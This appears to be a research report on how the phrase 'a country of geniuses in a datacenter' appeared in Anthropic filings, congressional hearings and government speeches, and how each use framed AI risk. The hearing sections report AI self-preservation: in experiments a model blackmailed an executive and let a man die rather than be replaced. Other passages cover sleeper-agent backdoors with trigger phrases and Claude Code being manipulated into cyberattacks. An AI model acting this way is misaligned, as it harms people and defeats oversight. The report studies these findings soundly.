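If "control" means keeping people from stealing or misusing the models, the request is about the same danger as the seven before it. The context favours this reading, because Anthropic introduced the list by talking about thieves and "bad actors" and mentioned them again in the sentence right after the list. The study would produce a set of security requirements.

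The wording fits the other reading better, in which "control" means control over what the models do. A thief would want any valuable model, agentic or not, so a concern about theft would give little reason to single out agentic ones. And if "control" only meant protection from thieves, "control over and security of" would be redundant. People who work on AI safety would probably recognise the concern about controlling what models do.

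Even on that reading, Anthropic did not state a harm in the request. It never told the White House that people might lose control of an AI system. It asked for a study of requirements that "may become appropriate" without saying why they might, so an official would have recognized the danger only if they already knew about it. It is fairest to record the request as a possible allusion to loss of control, separately from the named harms.

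### Accidents without a villain

Some of Anthropic's readers noticed the gap within a day. In a comment under a copy of Anthropic's summary on the forum LessWrong, Charlie Steiner complained that there was plenty about misuse and beating China but "nothing about accident/systematic risks". Steiner wanted the company to admit that bad things could happen even if nobody tried to misuse AI, and that to prevent them, companies might have to change what they build instead of only testing it afterwards. Steiner compared AI to cars, which have seatbelts and speed limits.

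The forum summary above Steiner's comment leaves out the study of agentic models, so the full filing answers the comment slightly better. The filing's section on the economy also covers a systemic effect that can happen without anyone intending harm. The complaint is right about accidents, though. Amodei wrote the next month that he was very concerned about deploying a country of geniuses without better tools for looking inside AI models, yet the company had not asked the White House to support research on such tools.

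Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column by a journalist who discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, said that the company used the word "safety" only in reference to the AI Safety Institute. That is true of the main text, though a footnote also cites the *International AI Safety Report*. The columnist compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, with national security as the peanut butter. The comparison fits biological weapons well, since Anthropic described that risk clearly in language the administration liked. It is doubtful that Anthropic raised the risk of loss of control at all.

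Companies had good reason not to open their filings with rogue AI, since officials had thousands of other submissions to read and could easily have set such a filing aside. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials had made beating China a major priority and had been dismantling or reshaping the previous administration's safety-focused policies. Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a February speech. *AI Safety Newsletter #50*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, cautioned that the companies' filings were "political documents" and not full or even entirely accurate accounts of what the companies believed.

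In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, export controls and data on AI's effects on work. He said these measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible", because policymakers saw the AI of the time as something like a new consumer app.

This explains why Anthropic asked for modest measures better than it explains why the company left out a reason for them. Anthropic was willing to include some unwelcome requests, such as keeping the AI Safety Institute, which Platformer described as "being gutted". The stated reason matters because officials tend to build the tests that people ask them for, and a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon will not show whether the model deceives the people running it. The testing capacity could still be useful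 against loss of control, and Steiner suspected that the request for national security testing was partly code for letting some alignment work continue.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much a plain sentence about loss of control would have hurt the company, but the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" did not convey that risk. When the Center for AI Safety summarised the filing, it repeated the phrase to explain what Anthropic wanted the government to prepare for, and gave the expected dates. The summary did not connect the phrase to any harm, although the Center works on AI risk. The text around the phrase in the filing does not name a harm either.

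### The Paris statement

Anthropic had been much more direct in a statement by Amodei that it published on 11 February 2025, 23 days before the filing. The statement was about the AI Action Summit in Paris, the meeting of governments, companies and researchers where Vance gave his speech. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to concentrate on keeping democracies ahead, the risks of AI and its economic effects.

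The statement is only about a page long and also contains the phrase twice. Amodei wrote that by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems would be like "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people", and used the phrase as a name for this. So he was already treating the country as literal eleven months before *The Adolescence of Technology*. His sentence ends with "profound economic, societal, and security implications", which is still capability framing. In the next sentence he mentioned opportunities greater than any previous technology had offered and "serious risks to be managed", but the paragraph doesn't specify any harms.

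The second use is about work. Amodei wrote that AI could be "highly disruptive" as well as good for growth, and then that a country of geniuses could bring "the largest change to the global labor market in human history". That paragraph can be coded as "risk", with economic disruption as the harm. The March filing has a very similar passage, which also advertises Anthropic's new index of how people use AI at work, but it doesn't contain the word "disruptive".

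Between the two uses, Amodei referred to "the autonomous risks of powerful AI systems" and to a report by nearly 100 experts, the *International AI Safety Report*, on catastrophic misuse and "loss of control" scenarios. He added that Anthropic's research had found that AI models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals unless developers train them very carefully. In March, Anthropic also cited the report to the White House, but only to support its own sentence on biological and cyber risks.

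The most likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic adapted its wording to its reader, although only drafts or testimony from the people who wrote the filing could confirm this. The two documents also had different purposes, as Amodei was criticising a summit for its lack of urgency, while the White House had asked for policies that would promote American leadership. A lack of space can't explain the difference, because the later document is many times longer. A lack of concern could explain it only if Anthropic changed its mind in February and changed it back by April.

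Both documents date from a period when Amodei was using the phrase mostly to talk about national power. In the January 2025 essay on export controls that 404 Media quoted, he had called the outcome in which China gets its own geniuses a "bipolar world" and added that it might not stay balanced. The phrase and the rivalry appear in the same sentence in that essay, so the code does not depend on a wide window of surrounding text.

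### Summaries, later filings and the 2026 essay

Anthropic published a summary of the March filing on its website the same day. The summary kept the four properties word for word but dropped the phrase. It also made the forecast firmer. The filing had said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, but the summary said that Anthropic expected it to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, "as our CEO Dario Amodei writes". In the essay, Amodei had allowed that it might take much longer. Near the end, the summary mentions "serious risks posed by increasingly capable AI systems". This refers to risk more directly than anything near the phrase in the filing, though it names no harm.

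In April 2025, Anthropic wrote to the Commerce Department about chip export rules. The opening of its announcement, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), refers to "powerful new AI systems" rather than "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and argues that America's lead in computing power is essential to both security and prosperity.

By June 2026 Amodei's proposals were less modest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic released with proposed legislation, he called for mandatory outside testing of the most advanced models and for a government power to block their release, similar to aircraft regulation. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He said the risks were now "clearly here" and cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had alarmed people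 responsible for computer security.

The phrase appears outside the section that makes these demands. In the opening, Amodei wrote that a year or two more of progress would probably produce a country of geniuses, and that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the full country in the time Congress takes to pass a law. This use emphasizes how capable AI could become and how soon. The phrase appears again in the section on geopolitics, where he imagined a country of 100 million geniuses, twice as many as in January, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He compared a nation with powerful AI facing one without it to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. The geniuses in this passage follow orders, so someone who quoted it would pass on a strong argument for getting ahead of China but nothing about whether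 the geniuses might disobey.

| Document and date | Audience | Phrase | Code for the paragraph around it | Loss of control in the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Governments and the public | Twice | Opportunity and risk, harm unspecified; opportunity and risk (economic disruption) | Named |
| White House filing, March 2025 | Administration officials | Twice, once as "inside" | Capability; arguably risk, harm unspecified | Possible allusion |
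| Web summary, March 2025 | The public | Absent | None | Absent; "serious risks" only |
| Policy essay, June 2026 | Policymakers and the public | Twice, plus two variants | Capability; rivalry | Named, as an area for mandatory tests |

The filing's second paragraph gets "arguably" because the harm is only implied by the wish that Americans should thrive.

### The prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which requires a prospectus telling investors about the company's business and the risks of buying its shares. The phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" doesn't appear in the short announcement by Anthropic (2026) or on the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describe the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This is only weak evidence that the phrase is absent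 from the whole filing, because the filing is so long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section on risks alone at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. A search of the full text for "geniuses" would show whether the phrase appears.

Whether or not Anthropic's S-1 used the phrase, it did warn investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a statement that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The incentives differ from those of March 2025. Shareholders can sue a company that hides an important risk, so its lawyers have reason to mention every risk they can think of, whereas a company that wants something from an administration has reason to mention the risks that the administration cares about.

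The co-founders' letter at the front of the filing makes a claim about the scale of AI's effects without mentioning geniuses. TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) quotes it as calling AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", a description that fits either good or bad effects.

Commentators disagreed about how much warning the prospectus contains. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who covers AI, found in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot". Both could be right, since a sentence about human extinction is extraordinary in a prospectus but easy to miss among 69,800 words about other risks.

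## Phrases in congressional testimony and debate

Jack Clark used Amodei's phrase at a House hearing on 25 June 2025 titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". In the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Clark uses the image twice and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network uses it once. Sixteen members attended, and none of the fourteen who asked questions after Clark introduced the phrase repeated it.

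Members had heard several other comparisons before Clark spoke. The chairman, John Moolenaar, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and described a new Cold War with China. Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from the film *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight what he called a "rogue AI army." He said that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, before knowing that it is safe, and that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. But he also used the clip to introduce a warning that China was trying to dominate AGI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans.

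Beall told the committee that the United States was in one race with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards artificial superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems no matter who built them. Two speakers had therefore raised loss of control before Clark spoke, so a member who worried about it later in the morning may not have got the idea from him.

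### Clark's definition

Clark opened by saying that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough without getting safety right. He then used the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to define powerful AI, and in the next sentence said that America needed to deal with the technology's risks. Fewer than 200 words later, after explaining why democracies should build the technology, he named the first risks, which were that people could misuse AI to harm national security and that AI systems could do things their creators did not intend.

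Coding this testimony by paragraph gives a different result for the transcript than for Clark's written statement, although he said almost exactly what he had written. The transcript puts the phrase and the unnamed risks in one paragraph instead of two, which changes the code from "capability" to "capability; risk, harm unspecified". Because the court reporter chooses the paragraph breaks in a transcript, a window with a fixed number of sentences or words is safer for speech.

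Clark borrowed his definition from Anthropic's March submission to the White House, but he discussed loss of control much more directly than the company had. He gave "accident risks" their own heading in his written statement and described the test in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive. He also asked Congress to fund federal testing for these "further afield" risks as well as for national security risks. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic now had a good example, since the model in the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025, two months after the submission. This can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei had already mentioned Anthropic's research on deceptive models in his Paris statement that February.

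### Beall's missiles

At the hearing, Seth Moulton asked how the United States could start working towards an international agreement on the most dangerous uses of AI. Mahnken, a defence scholar and the third witness, answered that America should lead its allies towards a democratic approach. Beall named three areas in which the government needed to know what it wanted.

Beall used Clark's image when discussing what he called strategic stability. He said that "a country full of geniuses" inventing new ballistic missiles or missile defences could alter the strategic situation around the world and become very urgent. He didn't explain why defences would be a problem. The usual argument is that nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack, so a country that could stop the retaliation might be tempted to strike first, or its rivals might fear that it would.

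Beall's sentence is coded as risk, with military instability as the harm, and the sentence alone supports that code. Beall gave the geniuses a task and said what might follow if they did it well, neither of which the phrase specifies. The geniuses design what they are asked to design, and the danger comes from what governments do with the results. It isn't clear whether "we" in Beall's "if we have" meant Americans or everyone, but the argument works either way.

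Beall's other two areas were weapons that choose their own targets and superintelligence. For superintelligence he used a different comparison, saying AIs might be as much smarter than humans as humans are than snails. Moulton then ran out of time. Beall had warned about loss of control in his opening statement, but evidently did not see "country of geniuses" as the natural phrase for discussing it.

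### Clark's answer to Tokuda

Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked who should pay for AI's costs. She mentioned that Amodei had publicly raised the idea of a "token tax", under which a small share of the revenue from language models would go to the government to offset economic disruption. She also mentioned a possible loss of 10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs, crediting the figure to her colleague Shontel Brown, who had talked about jobs but given no number. Tokuda then asked whether companies such as Anthropic should invest directly in the power grids and other infrastructure they rely on.

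Clark replied that Anthropic worked closely with its partners and the communities where it built. He added that if the company was right and systems with "the property of a country of geniuses" were built in several years, it would make sense to look "with fresh eyes" at the technology and the societal changes it might be causing. He said Congress would need to be ready for that conversation in about three or four years.

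The answer leaves the question of payment open, and the phrase helps Clark postpone it by suggesting that very large changes are coming and that discussion of them can wait until they arrive. This fits badly with his earlier testimony. He had told Darin LaHood that extremely powerful systems would exist in the next 18 months or so, and had told Moulton that it was hard to convey how little time there was to act. The two timelines are compatible if Clark meant that society would change a couple of years after the technology appeared, but he did not say so.

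Clark named no harm. He referred to "societal changes", which could be good or bad, so his sentence is capability framing. The only harm mentioned in the exchange is the job losses in Tokuda's question. Including the question in the window seems right for testimony, but a coder who does so should record that the words were Tokuda's.

| Use | What the geniuses do | Code for the sentence | Code for the full statement or answer |
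|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, opening statement | Nothing specific; they illustrate a definition | Capability | Capability; opportunity; rivalry; risk (misuse, loss of control) |
| Beall, answering Moulton | Invent missiles and missile defences | Risk (military instability) | Risk (military instability, autonomous weapons); capability |
| Clark, answering Tokuda | Possibly cause "societal changes" | Capability | Capability; job losses appear only in the question |

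### What the members took up

Two members asked about Anthropic's experiments. Krishnamoorthi described one that the company had published the week before, in which an AI named Alex learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. He said that Alex had chosen to save itself when given the chance to let Kyle die. Clark first spoke of extreme circumstances and edge cases, then answered "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes.

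Neal Dunn of Florida had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter, though he was unsure which company's model it involved. He told Clark it was disturbing to think "my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data, and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, and suggested that the severe risks could come from Chinese models, where nobody would hear about such behaviour. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could go into "a sleeper mode", behaving one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark confirmed that a developer can train a model to seem fine until it meets a trigger word or phrase, and then, for example, write insecure code. (The transcript has "writing in secure code", which reverses the meaning.) Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for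 this, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

Three members raised the subject of jobs. Brown asked which workers and communities were most at risk, with places like her Ohio district in mind, which had already gone through automation and offshoring. Ro Khanna, who put unemployment among college graduates in their twenties at 15 percent, asked whether to change the tax code to favour hiring people over robots or to create a federal programme of entry-level jobs. In reply to both, Clark recommended collecting more data from AI companies. When Khanna asked for other ideas, Beall said he worried about a future in which people are not just unemployed but "unemployable".

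Two members of Congress compared AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Zach Nunn called AI the Manhattan Project of our generation. Ritchie Torres wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the same "fierce urgency", and asked Clark whether the comparison was apt. Clark answered that it was partly a false analogy, because private companies had developed frontier AI, but that the project had been right to secure its core resources inside the United States. For AI these are energy and computing power, so the comparison led to a discussion of electricity rather than of the bomb's effects.

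Torres also said that the first country to reach artificial superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. An hour earlier, Beall had used the same term for a race in which the technology itself was the danger, and Tokuda used it in Beall's sense. Citing his testimony, she described superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats. She asked the witnesses to answer in writing whether a loss of control by any state, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Clark's written answers from September cover questions from Moulton and Haley Stevens, but not hers, and don't use the phrase. They refer to the "2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge", in an argument against selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

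Dusty Johnson of South Dakota suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many members. Beall had said in his opening statement that there could be a crisis if any nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence. Johnson summarised him as having said that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, which left out the possibility that America might cause it. He concluded that America had to win, then asked whether putting safety first would slow the country down.

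Witnesses also picked up words from members. Ashley Hinson accused the Chinese Communist Party of stealing American innovations to "weaponize" them. Beall thanked her for using that word instead of Clark's term, "misuse", because strong language made the stakes clear. "Weaponize" implies an enemy, while misuse might also come from a careless company or a lone criminal.

### Did the experiments carry the warning better than the image?

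One explanation is that a concrete finding conveys danger better than an image of abundance. A member who hears that a model threatened to reveal an affair is given an agent, an action and a victim, and needs only to be told that the model might do the same outside a laboratory. The phrase "a country of geniuses" leaves the listener to imagine most of those details. Dunn's question about his banking data shows that he easily applied the experiment to his own life.

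Clark, too, seems to have found the experiment more useful. Near the end of the hearing, Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI that conducts its own research and writes its own rules. Clark answered with the experiment rather than the country of geniuses, which would have been an obvious fit, and said that you wouldn't want a system that occasionally tries to blackmail you "to design its own successor". Beall added that AI systems are grown more than built, and that a system able to build its successors was the red line where the danger starts, and Moran strongly agreed.

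The case is weaker than it looks because the members already knew more about the experiments than about the image. Dunn knew about the blackmail test before the hearing, and Krishnamoorthi's example about Kyle was not in Clark's testimony. Dunn was also the first person to mention sleeper behaviour aloud, although Clark's written statement cites Anthropic's research on it. The members may have asked about these experiments because they or their staff had read about them and prepared questions, and a phrase they first encountered that morning would have had little chance of being repeated.

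Another difference is that Clark used the image to define a term, and people rarely question a definition unless they disagree with it. Listeners are more likely to respond to a finding that a model resorts to blackmail. A member might well have repeated the image if Clark had used it to warn that AI might blackmail its owners.

The members also weren't especially drawn to concrete language. Both Torres and Tokuda used "superintelligence", which is more abstract than "a country of geniuses". *The Matrix* is vivid but fictional. Members had ways of talking about very powerful AI before Clark offered another, and comparisons with the Cold War and the Manhattan Project suited a committee on China particularly well. Only two of the fourteen members raised the experiments and none raised the phrase, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

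The most likely explanation is that members had prepared their questions and that the phrase served as a definition, but a single hearing can't separate these factors from the effect of concreteness. Drafts of the members' questions would help separate them, as would a hearing at which a witness revealed an experiment that nobody had heard of. The experiments conveyed only part of the warning. Dunn began with a concern about what an American model had done, and within two questions he and Clark were discussing Chinese models.

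### Chhabra's testimony

That December, another Anthropic witness, head of national security Tarun Chhabra, testified before a Senate subcommittee on East Asia and cybersecurity, again about competition with China. Chhabra (2025) wrote in *Statement for the Record* that "powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration" and would speed up economic growth and reshape national security. "Powerful AI" is Amodei's term, but the thirteen-page statement does not define it or mention geniuses.

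Chhabra most wanted senators to remember that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most significant factor America could control. He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best China could make, and that there were probably about a hundred times as many of them. He wrote that relaxing the controls might come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. The argument works without the phrase. Amodei's January 2025 essay had presented countries of geniuses as the purpose of the chips, but Chhabra could leave that step out because the subcommittee was already meeting to discuss how to stay ahead of China in AI.

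Chhabra did describe something rather like a small country of geniuses at work. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by what it assessed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second, while people intervened only at strategic decision points. He told the subcommittee that such systems could now "do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers". His example includes independence, speed and the replacement of many skilled people, all of which are in Amodei's definition. It also has victims and a suspected culprit. This report codes it as risk (cyberattack) and rivalry.

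The statement barely mentions loss of control. Chhabra lists "misaligned behavior" among the dangers of Chinese models, and complains that leading Chinese laboratories, unlike most big American ones, don't normally publish tests for it. Clark had told the House that models from every major laboratory showed behaviour like Claude's in the blackmail test. Both hearings were about China, so the topic doesn't explain the difference, but Chhabra's job may, since a head of national security would be expected to concentrate on adversaries.

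Chhabra warned that if China won, its "engineers of the soul" would shape AI around the world. He took the phrase, Stalin's description of writers as instruments of the state, from a 2017 address by John Garnaut, a former adviser to the Australian government. The phrase conveys a warning to listeners who know it was Stalin's and, unlike "a country of geniuses", specifies what the people it describes are working on.

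### Sanders and the company leaders

Bernie Sanders built much of his Senate speech of 25 February 2026 from statements by company leaders. He told his colleagues to hear from the owners and leaders of the AI revolution "in their own words". According to the Congressional Record, he quoted Amodei and OpenAI's charter, along with predictions by Elon Musk that AI and robots "will replace all jobs", by Bill Gates that humans "won't be needed for most things", and by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

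Both Amodei quotations appear to come from *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asks readers to imagine a literal country of geniuses, so Sanders or his staff had probably seen the phrase and chosen not to quote it. Unlike "geniuses in a datacenter", the lines they picked compare AI with people or are about replacing their labour.

OpenAI's charter presents systems that outperform humans as the company's goal, and Musk went on to say that working would be "optional", which sounds like a promise. Sanders turned these lines into warnings by asking what happens to workers who have lost their jobs, and how they would feed their families or pay for housing. He added an estimate from his committee staff's report that automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, including 47 percent of truck drivers' jobs and 64 percent of accountants'. He could have used "a country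 of geniuses" in the same way, but he would have needed another sentence or two to explain its connection to jobs like truck driving.

To argue that humans could lose control of AI, Sanders relied on experts and on behaviour that developers had already seen. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told him there was a real chance of this happening. "AI already does weird stuff," Sanders said. "It can lie. It can cheat. It can even blackmail." Speaking eight months after Clark's testimony, he gave no source for the blackmail and didn't mention Anthropic's test or its artificial set-up. His brief reference gives some support to the idea that the experiments spread more easily than the image of a "country of geniuses", though Sanders is much more likely to have heard of them through press reports than through a House hearing he did not attend.

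Sanders proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers, which would give democracy "a chance to catch up". He also said that America should not race China or anyone else to build an AI that destroys the planet. The datacenter is the only part of Amodei's phrase that legislators can act on, because it needs land and electricity. Sanders pointed to a Meta project in Louisiana that would use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes.

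A month later he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez unveiled a bill to pause all new data center construction until AI safeguards were in place. The same day, Senator Mark Warner called the idea of a moratorium "idiocy" and said it would give China an edge, as Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026) reported. The two sides were arguing about whether to build the data centers, and neither needed Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to make its case.

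### Congress later in 2026

Web searches found no member of Congress using "country of geniuses" at any time, and no witness using it before Congress after June 2025. This is only weak evidence that no one did, because search engines cover hearing transcripts poorly and committees can take months to publish them. Only a search of the full 2026 transcripts and the *Congressional Record* could confirm it.

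In September 2026, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more broadly willing to regulate AI development. Sanders arranged a private briefing on AI's dangers for senators of both parties, with Hinton among the speakers, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. When Amodei called for the industry to pace its development of AI, some lawmakers answered that this was not enough and asked for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). "Superintelligence" looks like a term that a bill could define and prohibit more easily than "a country of geniuses."

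At the end of that month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, reprinted as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he recalled that about a thousand AIs calling themselves the "Swarm" had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said that if companies automated AI research, they would have swarms hundreds of times larger. He then compared people's future role to that of a board of directors overseeing "a company composed entirely of AIs" and relying on the AIs' own explanations to know what was going on.

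Kokotajlo was describing much the same thing as Amodei, a very large number of capable AIs working together at high speed. But the swarm has already attacked someone, and the company of AIs comes with an explanation of who is nominally in charge and why they might not really be. The comparison itself includes the warning about loss of control, rather than leaving it for a page later, so a senator who remembered only the board of directors would remember that the overseers couldn't see for themselves.

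In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing'*. By then Amodei had spent much of the year warning about AI in plain terms and asking for mandatory tests, so Moreno was not necessarily reacting to the phrase "a country of geniuses".

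## Phrases in government speeches and documents

Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, used Amodei's phrase in a speech in New York on 18 February 2025, sixteen days before Anthropic used it in a submission to the White House. A dozen English-language web searches covering British ministers and Parliament, the White House, the Pentagon, central banks and Singapore found no other government official using it. The searches left out most individual speeches and every European Union institution except the European Central Bank, and they matched meaning rather than exact words, so other officials may well have used the phrase. But the searches should have found it more than once if it had become a stock expression among ministers and regulators.

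### A central banker's footnote

*Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future* (Barr, 2025) is a speech about how AI might change the economy, given at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Barr first described agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals on their own initiative. He then said "some speculate" that its ultimate application could be a "country of geniuses in a data center", which he explained as a collective intelligence that surpasses people at solving problems and collaborating.

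A footnote to the sentence cites *Machines of Loving Grace*, so the quotation is fully credited. It counts as uptake because Barr had no connection to Anthropic. He spoke before the company's March filing and Clark's June testimony, so neither could have been his source. People in the room, however, heard the idea attributed only to "some".

Barr left out Amodei's estimate that such systems could arrive as early as 2026, and Barr's word "speculate" makes them sound more remote than Amodei did. But "collective" keeps the idea of many copies working together, which Anthropic dropped when it described powerful AI to the White House.

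The sentence is coded as "capability", and the rest of the paragraph doesn't change that. The word "risks" first appears two paragraphs later. Barr first named a harm, the displacement of some workers, four paragraphs after that.

The rest of Barr's speech described two scenarios. In the incremental one, AI helps people do their present jobs better, and investors who expected more may suffer a market correction like the one after the dot-com boom. In the transformative one, AI "becomes the scientist" and directs research itself, which might bring cures for genetic diseases and faster progress on fusion energy. The country of geniuses belongs in this second scenario, but Barr did not mention it again there. He warned in plain terms that some workers might lose their jobs and that a handful of firms might dominate the economy.

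Barr's warning about finance is harder to classify. He said that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation, and so feed asset bubbles and crashes. A bank that deploys such an agent presumably doesn't want it to manipulate markets or cause a crash, so the warning is close to one about loss of control. But Barr discussed it as a problem of financial stability, so a coder should probably enter "risk (market instability)" and note the overlap.

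Barr's speech as a whole is coded for capability, opportunity and risk. The risks he raised were job losses, concentrated power, catastrophic misuse and market instability. The speech is not coded for rivalry, because Barr never mentioned China, although he was addressing a foreign policy audience, and he called for governments, companies and researchers to collaborate on keeping AI from becoming a weapon. He said the views were his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues, so the speech is evidence of one official's reading, not of a Federal Reserve position.

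### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, four and a half months after Anthropic's submission. The plan does not use the phrase "country of geniuses", and it uses the words "powerful AI" only as an ordinary description. Officials wrote that "the most powerful AI systems" might soon pose new national security risks, and in the same sentence gave cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as examples. They meant the strongest models of the day and their near successors, not a technology with Amodei's six properties. Anthropic, by contrast, had named no harms in the section where it introduced its phrase.

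Anthropic wrote the same day, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. A comparison of the plan and the submission largely supports this claim if it means only that the two overlap.

| Subject | Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Keep the AI Safety Institute and test models for national security risks | The same body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models for these risks |
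| Chips | Control the H20 and review licence-free orders | Stricter enforcement and new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment; nothing on the H20 |
| Electricity | 50 gigawatts of new capacity for AI by 2027 | Faster permits and a stronger grid; no such target |
| Federal use of AI | Wider and faster | Wider and faster |
| Work | Better data on AI's effects | Federal agencies to study AI's effects on the labour market |
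| Control of models | A study of security requirements for highly agentic models | Research on interpretability and control |

Overlap is weak evidence of influence here. Thousands of others also sent submissions, and some, including OpenAI, asked for faster energy construction and wider federal use of AI. An administration that wanted to win a race with China might have chosen both policies without hearing from any company. A match on an unusual or very specific request would be better evidence, because few others would have made it. Anthropic's most specific requests were the 50 gigawatts and the H20 controls, and neither is in the plan. Earlier that month, the government had instead told Nvidia that it would allow H20 sales to China.

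It is easier to show borrowing in the opposite direction, since Anthropic had taken up the administration's word "dominance".

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because Anthropic had not asked for research into the inner workings of AI models, yet the plan proposes a programme on interpretability and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency. Officials argued that developers often cannot explain or predict what a model does, which makes it hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Amodei's April essay on interpretability had raised a different concern, that models might deceive people or seek power, but the research could help with both. Many researchers had been asking for such work for years, so the similarity to Amodei's essay doesn't show that the officials had read it. But the proposal does suggest that Anthropic could have raised the control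 of AI systems more openly in March, provided it talked about reliability.

Anthropic had reasons to stress its agreement with the White House. In October 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and one of three officials who signed the Action Plan's introduction, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. A week later Amodei published a defence, citing Anthropic's federal contracts and its public support for the plan as signs of agreement with the administration (*Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, Axios, 2025).

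Anthropic had told the White House seven months earlier to expect a "country of geniuses", but Sacks objected when Clark, one of the company's leaders, said outright that he was afraid.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a claim much like Amodei's without using his words. She told the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025 that during the last budget negotiations, "we" had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes the passage and treats it as a sign that the range of respectable opinion on AI had shifted significantly.

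She had said something similar fourteen weeks earlier, at the Paris AI summit: "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Both speeches put the event in roughly the same period. But in February she attributed the forecast to unnamed others, as Barr did in a speech a week later, and by May she was using "we". A listener in May would reasonably have taken it for the Commission's own assessment.

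The passage is capability framing. Von der Leyen used the prospect of human-like reasoning in machines to argue for a flexible budget that could "respond fast" to innovations nobody could predict. She did not say whether such reasoning would be good or bad.

Documentary evidence links the forecast to Amodei, although it shares no distinctive words with anything he wrote and a researcher would normally presume it was independent. The Commission disclosed its basis for the forecast after what critics called a lengthy process. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces an open letter in which these critics wrote that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

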